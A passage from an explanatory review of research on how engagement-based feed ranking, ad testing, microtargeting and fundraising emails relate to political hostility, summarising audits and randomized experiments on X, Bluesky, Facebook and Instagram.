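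The audit could also understate the influence of ranking because the algorithm partly shapes the chronological timeline too. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them, and users may learn to write what it promotes. The participants were not typical of Twitter's users. They came from an online crowd-working site, and 78% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

### Replies to posts that users oppose

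The ranking learns from users' behaviour, yet it selects political posts that the same users would rather not see. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, propose that this happens because people reply to posts they oppose, and the system promotes such posts in response to those replies.

The study covered 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their personal values on a scale from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes 19 basic values. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that the theory arranges these values in a circle to show which support each other and which conflict. For example, achievement centres on the individual and caring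 on others. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values that each post expressed.

Epstein and colleagues used a browser extension to collect each user's algorithmic "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the user has chosen. They analysed only posts from followed accounts, so that posts by strangers could not account for the result, and measured which ones the For You feed was more likely to include. The For You feed favoured posts that expressed tradition, security and conformity to rules, and disfavoured posts that expressed caring and concern for others.

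The researchers compared these patterns with users' own values using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed and 0 when they are unrelated. People's stated values matched the posts of the accounts they followed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation between their stated values and what the algorithm amplified was −0.15, so the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with users' values. Yet both Democrats and Republicans believed that the feed was mildly aligned with their values.

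The results for users' own reactions suggest where the mismatch might come from:

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People liked and reposted what fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values, and for Democrats the relation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions. Epstein and colleagues note, however, that the platform's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. (The reading reported by NYU's center implies an even larger gap, of 54 to 1.)

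A feed that weights replies heavily can rank an attack above a post the user is more likely to like, as with drafts A and B, and the effect can grow as the model learns from each reply. Suppose a user who supports the hospital has a 1% chance of liking a post that attacks its supporters, and a 1% chance of replying indignantly. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as 27, the post scores 0.01 + 0.27, or 0.28. The user sees the post and argues with it. If the model then raises its estimate of a reply to similar posts to 2%, the next attack scores 0.55. The user never wanted to see either post, but may not block or mute the accounts that posted them if they enjoy winning arguments or feel obliged to answer.

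Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a summary for the public, describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The data contradict this for likes and reposts, which make up most engagement. The evidence about replies is thin because they were only 6.8% of the 961 likes, reposts and replies recorded from 149 people, or about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues present the feedback loop as consistent with their results and call for a causal test with a larger sample.

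The negative correlation could also have arisen more simply, without the algorithm learning what any one person dislikes, because the amplification figure for each value is an average over users. Any feed that promoted tradition and demoted caring would conflict with the values of people who rank caring highly. Epstein and colleagues also found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A system that simply favoured popular posts could therefore create the gap between the parties, and the gap would reflect who is most active on X. The gap itself appears reliable, since a second, preregistered study, whose analysis the researchers fixed in advance, found a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

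None of these figures measures hostility. A post can praise tradition without attacking anyone, or share a reader's values while showing contempt for the other party. The link to divisive tactics depends on combining the study with earlier ones. Rathje and colleagues found that posts about the opposing side drew more comments and shares, and the 2023 audit found that left-leaning users got many more posts from the right. Both findings fit the reply mechanism, but it would be tested much more directly by a study that labelled hostility in the posts people replied to and then followed their feeds.

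### Ranking systems with several aims

A live feed reflects more than its engagement formula, so an audit cannot attribute all its results to engagement. In the 2023 audit, Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,387 times in the engagement-ranked timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones, an increase of 1,236. The next-largest increase for any other account was 144. The technology newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that the company had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the allegation was true, some of the effect Milli and colleagues measured came from that code rather than from engagement.

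Companies also add ranking signals intended to improve on engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms survey users about individual posts, train models to predict the answers and use the predictions in ranking. These signals may reduce hostility, in which case ranking by engagement alone would promote more of it than the audits found. The mixture of signals can also change a feed's political balance as well as its tone. According to Nature Asia (2026), a separate study of X using 2023 data found that the algorithmic feed contained more conservative and activist posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets. A feed might therefore be more hostile partly because it shows posts from different accounts.

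Isolating the effect of engagement requires changing one part of the ranking formula while keeping the rest the same, which usually only the company can do. Rathje and colleagues recount a New York Times report on one such test at Facebook. Posts that users rated "bad for the world" received more engagement than others. When the company tried ranking them lower, engagement fell, and it decided against the change. The test suggests that engagement conflicted with users' judgements there, although "bad for the world" could cover falsehoods and gore as well as attacks on a group.

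X later changed how it counted replies. In August 2026, responding to the study by Epstein and colleagues, the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that a month earlier the company had multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data or definition that would let outsiders check the size of the drop. But his account supports the idea that angry replies were influencing what the feed promoted. After the change, X still treated replies as a sign of success, but it gave more weight to conversations between friends than to arguments with strangers.

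## Randomized experiments on social media feeds

Audits can show which posts a ranking system favours, but not whether reading them changes anyone. A person whose feed is full of attacks on Republicans may have disliked Republicans before opening the app. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning feeds at random. The groups then start out alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from either the feeds or luck. Statistical tests estimate how often luck alone would produce a difference at least that large.

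Some experiments test whether ranking by engagement makes people see more divisive posts. Others test whether a different feed changes how people feel about the opposing party or what they think about policy. Engagement ranking increases exposure to outrage and politics, but researchers have found its effects on people's attitudes much harder to detect.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, lets anyone build a feed that other users can adopt, so outside researchers can write the ranking formula. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds. The experiment ran for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Participants agreed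 to log in twice a day, to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, and to answer a weekly survey. Of the 1,834 who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between the feeds.

The chronological feed showed the newest posts first. The engagement feed started with the posts that had drawn the most reactions across Bluesky in the past day and week, then chose those most similar to posts the user had liked. The third feed, called "diversified extremity", began with the same ranking but lowered some political posts and raised others. The researchers wrote all the ranking code, so no hidden rule could explain the results. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, a secret boost for Elon Musk's posts might explain the results.

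The engagement feed contained more moral outrage, more political posts and more toxic posts than the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports an increase in outrage and political content of roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The later figure seems to apply only to outrage, since Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election. The engagement feed had 13% to 17% more toxic posts, according to a third-party summary of the paper.

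None of these categories is the same as a divisive tactic. The toxicity software scored posts on whether they were rude or disrespectful and likely to make people leave a discussion. One of the researchers' examples of a toxic post is a string of swear words about a graphics program's menus. Their "intergroup" category covers posts about social groups, hostile or not, and one example is a claim that undocumented residents pay more in healthcare taxes than their care costs. The original intergroup classifier matched human coders' labels only 62% of the time, so the researchers replaced it with a language model that matched them 80%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that engagement ranking promotes outrage and politics than that it promotes attacks on groups.

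Unlike outside auditors, the researchers could also separate the part of the ranking based on popularity across Bluesky from the part based on the user's own network. Popular posts from outside the network were consistently more toxic than posts from inside it (15.8% versus 10.0% at the peak). The third-party summary reports that only 13.6% of participants ever reacted to toxic content, and that the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of those reactions. A feed that ranks by community-wide popularity can therefore show everyone what a small, active minority responds to.

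Two features of the design affect how far the percentages generalize. The baseline chronological feed drew on posts from across Bluesky, whereas the one in Milli and colleagues' audit contained only posts from accounts the user followed. The split into periods before and after the election was also not in the original plan, according to the study's published peer reviews. Activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, and people who joined after the start of September expressed slightly more outrage than earlier users. Random assignment still makes the comparison between feeds fair in each period, but it can't establish whether the election itself made the engagement feed's effect larger.

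### Effects on the Bluesky users

The engagement feed led participants to perceive more animosity between the parties, especially after the election. Each week, participants estimated how their own party felt about the other party and how the other party felt about theirs. According to the third-party summary, the increases were about 3.5 points for their own party's dislike and 4.5 points for the other party's, on scales from 0 to 100.

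The researchers expected people who saw more toxic posts to think that others found such posts acceptable. Instead, these participants rated toxic political posts as less acceptable to other Bluesky users than people on the chronological feed did, by 5.2 points before the election and 4.8 points after it. The participants underestimated how tolerant other users were. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often draw angry objections, so a reader sees a fight and concludes that the community disapproves. That explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, hostile replies can make hostility look less acceptable while also making the two parties look further apart.

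About 6% of posts on Bluesky were toxic, but people on the chronological feed overestimated the share by about 33 percentage points. Before the election, people on the engagement feed overestimated it by nearly four points less, even though their feed contained more toxic posts.

Participants' positions on six issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control, did not become more or less extreme. The engagement and chronological groups differed by an average of less than half a point on a 100-point scale. The effect on participants' own feelings toward the other party is less clear. One peer reviewer interpreted an early version of the results as showing less animosity on the chronological feed, but the third-party summary of the final paper describes only small, non-significant differences in political sectarianism, a measure that combines distance, dislike and moral contempt.

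The Bluesky study's sample was too small to establish whether the feeds changed users' own animosity. Before the experiment began, reviewers warned that about 530 people per feed would be too few to detect a realistic change. One reviewer cited an earlier experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, which had 17,635 participants and found effects on affective polarization of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. According to the third-party summary, the Bluesky study was designed to detect effects of 0.20 standard deviations, more than three times the largest of those. The researchers responded by making perceived animosity a main outcome and treating users' own animosity as exploratory.

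According to Northwestern's account, the engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. The supplementary results are more mixed. People on the engagement feed reacted slightly more to posts about social groups (by 0.5 percentage points), but less to toxic posts (by 1.6 points) and negative posts (by 4.4 points). These figures show no sign that people shown a feed full of outrage began to seek out more of it within eight weeks.

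### The diversified extremity feed

The third feed started with the engagement ranking and adjusted it only for political posts. The researchers lowered political posts by "super-posters", people who post more than five times in 24 hours, and those that software classified as likely to be toxic. They raised political posts classified as constructive, meaning specific or well-reasoned points made without disrespect. The researchers first called this feed "representative", but renamed it after a reviewer objected that it was not representative of topics, opinions or the balance between left and right.

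The alternative feed contained less outrage, fewer toxic posts and less politics than the engagement feed. Kellogg Insight attributes this to limiting super-posters, the accounts that post the most, without any decision about content. That is misleading, because the formula also penalized toxic political posts directly. Part of the drop in toxicity therefore came from that penalty, and the experiment cannot show how much would have come from limiting super-posters alone.

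Constructive posts were slightly rarer in this feed than in the engagement feed, although the formula was meant to promote them. The researchers found two reasons. About a tenth of the posts labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, typically a reasoned argument followed by an angry sentence, so the engagement feed promoted them for their outrage. Super-posters also wrote more constructive posts than other people did, not just more toxic ones, so limiting the most active accounts removed some useful political argument along with the abuse.

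After the election, people on this feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. They logged in about as often, but the study required two logins a day, so this is weak evidence that a platform could adopt the feed without losing users. The feed moved users' estimates of norms back toward other people's actual views before the election. It did not significantly change perceived animosity, according to the third-party summary.

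### Switching the algorithm off at Facebook and Instagram

The best-known evidence that feed ranking leaves attitudes unchanged comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting users with chronological ones for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But the researchers detected no change in affective polarization, issue polarization or other main political attitudes.

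Two related experiments changed parts of Facebook's feed. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither detectably changed political attitudes. Small samples are unlikely to explain these results, which come from tests of both the whole algorithm and some of its parts.

These experiments have limits. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticizes the chronological-feed study for not accounting for emergency changes that Facebook made to its algorithm after the election. Those changes reduced misinformation, so people who kept the algorithmic feed saw Facebook's usual ranking for only part of the experiment. The criticism concerns misinformation rather than hostility, but it shows how hard it is to study an algorithm that its owner can change midway.

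All the participants had also used the platforms before the experiment started. The algorithms may already have influenced their opinions or whom they followed, and those effects might have remained after the company switched the algorithms off. Testing this requires an experiment that switches an algorithm on.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on X, which in 2023 let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so random assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. About 85% of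 the 4,965 people in the final sample said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, which Republicans considered important
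- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively

On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The group in that comparison was about three times as large, so a small sample does not explain the missing effect.

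Switching the algorithm on or off did not detectably change affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarization with party identification in a single index, which changed by −0.004 standard deviations when they switched the algorithm on and by 0.002 when they switched it off. The reported significance level implies that the average effect of switching it on was at most about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Affective polarization alone could have changed slightly more than the index did, because party identification rarely changes in seven weeks.

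The researchers attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to changes in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users started to follow those accounts. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so these users would still see them after switching the algorithm off. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. They had found no such difference before the experiment.

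The difference between on and off might also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently from people who had kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove it, but the two groups might still differ in something the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control over what they see.

The content of the feeds suggests why opinions moved without a detectable rise in hostility. Posts from news organizations fell from 27% to 11% of what people saw, while entertainment posts rose from 42% to 52% and posts from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts rose more than liberal ones, and a user can become more worried about immigration after reading conservative activists without coming to dislike Democrats more. The study did not measure how hostile the posts were, so it tests the effect of X's whole algorithm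 rather than that of divisive tactics.

The shift could still increase issue polarization by widening the gap between the parties on policy. It appeared to come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to confirm that pattern.

### Moving or hiding hostile posts

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to find posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes and move them up or down in users' existing algorithmic feeds. The other posts kept their ordinary ranking. The experiment included 1,256 people and lasted ten days during the 2024 campaign. Moving the hostile posts down made people feel warmer toward the opposing party by about two points on the feeling thermometer, and moving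 them up made people feel colder by a similar amount.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that divisive content in a feed can change affective polarization. The change occurred in both directions, so it cannot have come merely from using the extension. But the average change was small, at two points out of 100, and a ten-day study cannot establish how long it lasts. The researchers also chose how far to move the posts, so their result shows the effect of deliberately changing the feed's hostility, not of replacing a neutral feed with an engagement-ranked one.

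In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from a random half of 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People whose extension hid toxic posts spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts also became less toxic.

This result comes from random assignment, unlike the correlations between hostile wording and sharing, so it shows that toxic posts themselves kept people on the platforms. A company that tunes its feed to increase viewing time therefore has a reason to show them, whether or not users like them. Toxicity is again broader than division, since it includes insults unrelated to politics.

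This result seems to conflict with the study by Brady, Doyle and colleagues, in which participants enjoyed a less toxic Bluesky feed and logged in steadily. But enjoying a feed is different from engaging with it, and those participants had agreed to log in whether they wanted to or not. The Bluesky feed also replaced the posts it moved down with others that its ranking predicted users would engage with. A platform might keep users by doing the same, but neither experiment tested this under ordinary conditions.

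### Why the experiments disagree about attitudes

The experiments differ in what they changed, where and for how long:

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants and length | Effect on users' own attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms switched off | About 23,000 and 21,000; three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 4,965; seven weeks | Policy views moved right when switched on; no detected change in affective polarization |
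| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down on X | 1,256; ten days | About two thermometer points |
| Brady, Doyle and colleagues | Three researcher-built feeds on Bluesky | 1,475 completed; eight weeks | No detected change in issue extremity; too few people to detect small changes in dislike |

The Meta result and the policy shifts on X could differ because of whether the algorithm was switched on or off. If an algorithm's lasting effect comes from the accounts people follow, switching it off leaves most of that effect in place. Experiments that paid people to leave Facebook fit this explanation, because people who leave also stop seeing posts from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues note that one such experiment in 2018 reduced political polarization. The direction of the switch cannot explain the results for affective polarization, however, because switching X's algorithm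 on or off had no detectable effect on it.

Duration does not explain the pattern either, since feelings changed in the ten-day experiment but not in the three-month ones. Exposure over years might still matter, especially for views that people rarely reconsider, but all the experiments were too short to measure that.

A better explanation is that the experiments changed different amounts of hostile content. Suppose an engagement-ranked feed has 12 hostile posts per hundred and a chronological feed has 9, close to the difference in Milli and colleagues' audit. Switching to chronological order removes three hostile posts, while an extension that targets hostility might remove ten. If removing ten makes people two points warmer toward the other party, and the effect is proportional, removing three makes them 0.6 points warmer. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment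 needs about 27,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a change, or fewer if it also measures each person's feelings beforehand. The null result on X doesn't rule out an effect this small, since 0.04 standard deviations would be one point on the same scale.

Switching a whole algorithm also changes many things besides hostility, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced incivility but increased political content, and it reduced the time people spent seeing either. On X, the algorithm showed people more posts from activists but also more entertainment. An experiment that moves only hostile posts avoids these offsetting changes, so it is a better test of whether hostility affects people, though a worse test of the overall effect of a company's algorithm.

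Platforms also differ. X's users saw a lot of politics, and its algorithm favoured one side. Bluesky's users lean left, so Democrats there mostly read posts by other Democrats, and Republicans are a small minority. An engagement-ranked feed on Bluesky might make Democrats think their own side is angrier without showing them many attacks from Republicans. Meta's experiments took place in 2020, before several algorithm changes and a second Trump presidency, and nobody has repeated them on Facebook's current feed with the same access.

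All of these experiments change some people's feeds and leave everyone else's the same, so comparing the groups misses any effect they share. Candidates and news outlets write for the whole audience. If engagement ranking rewards attacks and they respond by writing more of them, people in every group will see the extra attacks, including those with chronological feeds. The fall in toxic posts by Beknazar-Yuzbashev's participants suggests that ordinary users, at least, change what they write in response to what they see.

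## What political campaigns learn from testing and targeting

Candidates have a reason to write more attacks if attacks work, and many American campaigns run tests to find out what works. What they learn depends on how they measure success. A campaign can measure whether a message changes how people say they will vote, whether it brings supporters to the polls, how much money it raises or how far it spreads online. Persuasion is the best studied of these measures, and attacks have not consistently persuaded people better than other messages. Donations and online reach seem to favour worse behaviour, but the evidence for this is weaker.

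### Tests of campaign advertisements

In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that the firm Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns during the 2018 and 2020 elections. According to Semafor, Swayable worked in 2020 and 2022 for the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which supports the party's House candidates, and was due to lead the committee's message testing in 2024.

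The experiments covered 617 video advertisements. Swayable recruited people online and randomly assigned each person to watch either one of a campaign's advertisements or an unrelated public service video, such as one about texting while driving. People then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The archive includes every such test the firm ran in those elections, so campaigns could not leave out advertisements that failed.

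On a scale from 0 to 100, a single advertisement moved voting intentions by an average of 2.3 points in 2018. In 2020 the average was 1.2 points in congressional and other lower-level races and 0.8 points in the presidential race. With chance variation removed, the advertisements' effects had a standard deviation of 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 points in the lower-level 2020 races and 0.3 points in the 2020 presidential race. (The 2018 figure is from the article's errata, which correct the 1.5 in its text.) An advertisement one standard deviation above the average was therefore about one and a half times as effective as a typical one. Such differences are valuable to a campaign that reaches millions of people, even though they are tiny for any one viewer.

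Research assistants rated each advertisement's tone, messenger, emotion, appeals and use of evidence, and Hewitt and colleagues checked whether any of these features were associated with larger effects. In 39 comparisons across elections, they found only one feature with a reliable relationship to success, "pushiness", meaning how aggressively an advertisement tells viewers what to do or think. Pushier advertisements had larger effects on candidates' favourability ratings in both kinds of 2020 race, but not on voting intentions. The raters also often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy. Negative advertisements were not reliably more or less effective than positive ones. Together, the main features explained between none and 39% of the variation in effects on voting intentions, depending on the election.

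The correlation between negativity and persuasion can therefore be positive or negative, so testing can make one campaign more negative and another less so. Suppose a fifth of a campaign's drafts are hostile, and the campaign tests ten at a time and runs the best one. If the test measures persuasion perfectly, the winner is hostile about 26% of the time when the correlation between hostility and persuasion is 0.1, and about 14% of the time when it is −0.1. Errors in real tests would bring both figures closer to 20%.

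This result concerns negative advertising, which includes accurate criticism as well as divisive tactics. The archive covers only one side of American politics, and only advertisements that campaigns had decided to produce. If staff had thrown out their most vicious drafts, the tests could not show how those drafts would have performed. No one randomized the advertisements' features, either. A campaign might attack mainly when its candidate is unpopular, for example, which would make attacks look less effective than they are.

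People answered the survey questions right after watching an advertisement, and effects in a real campaign are far smaller. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that one viewing has about a hundredth of the effect on votes in the field that it has in the survey. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact in general elections almost never persuades meaningful numbers of voters. Actual votes are therefore too noisy to show which of two advertisements works better, so campaigns use stated voting intentions instead. They assume that the advertisement that does best in a survey also does best in the field, but nobody has tested this directly for a large set of political advertisements.

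Campaigns still have a strong incentive to test because their staff can't easily predict which messages will persuade people. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations suggest that a Senate campaign should spend about 10% to 13% of its media budget on experiments. A study summarised in Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* found that practitioners made poor predictions and that only 53% of them often used rigorous testing. Grow Progress sells such tests. So does Swayable, which reported from its 2025 data that the top tenth of advertisements could persuade people whatever issue they covered. If that is right, a campaign that runs tests does not need to focus on the most divisive issues to find a persuasive message.

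### Negative campaigning and turnout

In 1999, Lau and several co-authors pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and also found that negative political advertisements were no more effective than positive ones. They tested eleven hypotheses about special circumstances in which negativity might matter and rejected all of them. By 2007, the number of studies had more than doubled and their quality had improved. Lau, Sigelman and Rovner repeated the analysis that year in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* and reached the same main conclusions.

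One reason is that attacks can hurt the attacker. Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* reports that when an attack does lower people's opinion of its target, it tends to lower their opinion of the attacker even more. It also reports that the 2007 analysis found harms to the public, including less trust in government and a weaker sense that ordinary people can influence politics.

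Candidates may avoid some of the backlash by letting others attack for them. Katie Harbath, a former Meta executive, told The Washington Post that campaigns typically give their more negative and risky material to outside groups, according to extracts in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). She also said that politicians keep using negative advertisements because they work. The meta-analyses don't show that such advertisements generally work, although some attacks do succeed.

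Attacks could also win elections by bringing out supporters, as in the 100-voter example. Lau and colleagues found a hint that negative campaigns encourage partisans to vote and discourage independents. But only nine studies addressed the question, and the difference was not statistically significant, according to a passage quoted by Washington Monthly (2012). The finding also doesn't show whether an attack brings out more of the attacking campaign's supporters than its opponent's, which is what matters most to the campaign.

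Even large campaigns find that difference hard to measure. Aggarwal (2023) reports a field experiment on an $8.9 million digital advertising campaign and concludes that such campaigns probably have only modest effects on which side's supporters turn out in presidential elections. A state legislative candidate with a few thousand dollars could not learn from turnout records which of two drafts works better.

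### Choosing a message for each group

A tactic with no average advantage could still work well on a particular group, and microtargeting is meant to exploit such differences. *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a campaign could gain from microtargeting. MIT News describes the two-phase experiment in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.

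In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video advertisements about it. The policies were a proposed immigration law, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, and a universal basic income. The researchers used the answers to train a model that predicted how each advertisement would affect people with particular characteristics. For a person with characteristics x, the predicted effect of advertisement m was in essence

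effect(m, x) = predicted support after seeing m − predicted support without an advertisement

and the best message for that person was the one with the largest predicted effect. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned over 5,000 new people to one of four groups. One group saw the advertisement that the model chose for them, another saw the best advertisement for the population as a whole, and another saw an advertisement picked at random. The control group saw none.

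Targeting helps when different groups respond best to different messages. Suppose the hospital candidate has an advertisement about jobs that moves Democrats by six points and Republicans by one, and another about emergency care that moves both by three. If the parties are equally large, the jobs advertisement is the best single choice, with an average of 3.5 points. Sending jobs to Democrats and emergency care to Republicans raises the average to 4.5. If emergency care moved Republicans by only one point, the same as jobs, targeting would gain nothing.

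In the experiment, targeting by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Adding more characteristics, such as age and moral values, did not help. One likely reason is that each added characteristic splits the data into smaller groups, which makes the estimates less reliable. The advantage of targeting differed between the two policies and was smaller still in a second experiment based on a less common kind of campaign.

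The study implies that knowing someone's party can help a campaign decide which argument to send, but not that the argument should mention that party or attack the other one. The chosen advertisement might be about jobs, for example. The study measured support for policies, not how divisive the advertisements were, so it can't establish whether targeting selected more divisive ones.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that political campaigns get much poorer feedback than businesses do. A company that sells widgets on Facebook knows who bought one and can keep improving its targeting, but a campaign rarely knows whose mind it changed.

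In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a message of about 200 words for each person, rather than choosing from a fixed set of advertisements. Some messages used up to nine facts about the reader, including age, education, religion and political affiliation. Others used false facts about the reader, and a third kind made the best case GPT-4 could without any personal information. The table gives the change in support for each position, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

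| Issue | Not tailored | Tailored to true facts | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, tailored messages did no better than untailored ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Knowing more about a reader made no detectable difference, and no single attribute was more useful than the others. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have oversimplified each group, which would make its tailored messages stereotyped and off-putting. Wrong guesses about a reader could also make messages less persuasive, since messages about NATO had almost no effect when GPT-4 tailored them to false facts about the reader.

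Tappin and colleagues chose messages based on measured responses, whereas the GPT-4 study relied on the model's predictions of what people in a group would like, without feedback. A campaign that tested GPT-4's messages on voters would have learned to use the untailored ones for China and NATO. This is evidence against the idea that tuning for persuasion always leads to identity appeals. But GPT-4 is now an old model, the participants leaned liberal, and the study did not classify messages by whether they used identity appeals or attacks.

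Later experiments on tailoring written messages have had mixed results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that customized messages beat a single generic one. A study of climate messages aimed at individuals, described on the LSE Impact Blog (2025), also found no special advantage in tailoring. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* did find a small advantage for advertisements matched to readers' personalities, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage persisted when readers were warned. The first of these two studies asked people how persuasive an advertisement seemed, which may differ from how far it changed their minds. Both matched advertisements to personality,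 which is not a group identity, so neither result favours setting one group against another. Conversations raise separate questions about personalization because a model can respond to what a person says.

### What fundraising emails select for

Campaigns get faster and clearer feedback from fundraising emails than from persuasion. They can see within hours who opened a message and who donated. Most recipients already support the cause, so a message that insults the other side reaches few of the people it insults.

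*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) examined about 300,000 emails from the 2020 American election cycle. An earlier version by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, described in GESIS's *New research project reveals manipulative practices in political emails*, covered more than 100,000 emails from over 2,800 campaigns and organisations. Most of the emails used at least one of six manipulative tactics to get recipients to open them.

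These tactics appear to result partly from tuning. Blue State, a digital agency, gives as examples deadlines and subject lines that begin with "re:" or "fwd:", which make a mass email look like part of an earlier conversation. The agency writes that campaigns often use these tactics deliberately, guided by tests on their audiences. Campaigns measure success by opened emails or donations, and a misleading subject line can increase both without changing anyone's opinion.

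The evidence supports a link between fundraising signals and manipulation, but not necessarily division. A false deadline, for example, deceives the reader without attacking anyone. An archive of emails also contains only what campaigns sent, so researchers cannot tell from it which drafts campaigns rejected or which emails raised the most money. To find out whether choosing emails by the donations they raise favors hostile ones, researchers would need the campaigns' own test results, with the wording of every draft and the money it raised.

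### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal (2021), which obtained internal documents about the change, reported that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented it as a way to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. Facebook began measuring success by how much people interacted, especially with friends and family, instead of how long they spent passively watching professional content.

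Political parties told Facebook that they had changed their posts in response to its new ranking. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* quotes an internal report in which parties in the EU, Taiwan and India said the change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook". The Washington Post, in an article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), described an internal document from April 2019 about a research trip to the European Union. European politicians had told the company's team that the new ranking had changed politics "for the worse", and Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online.

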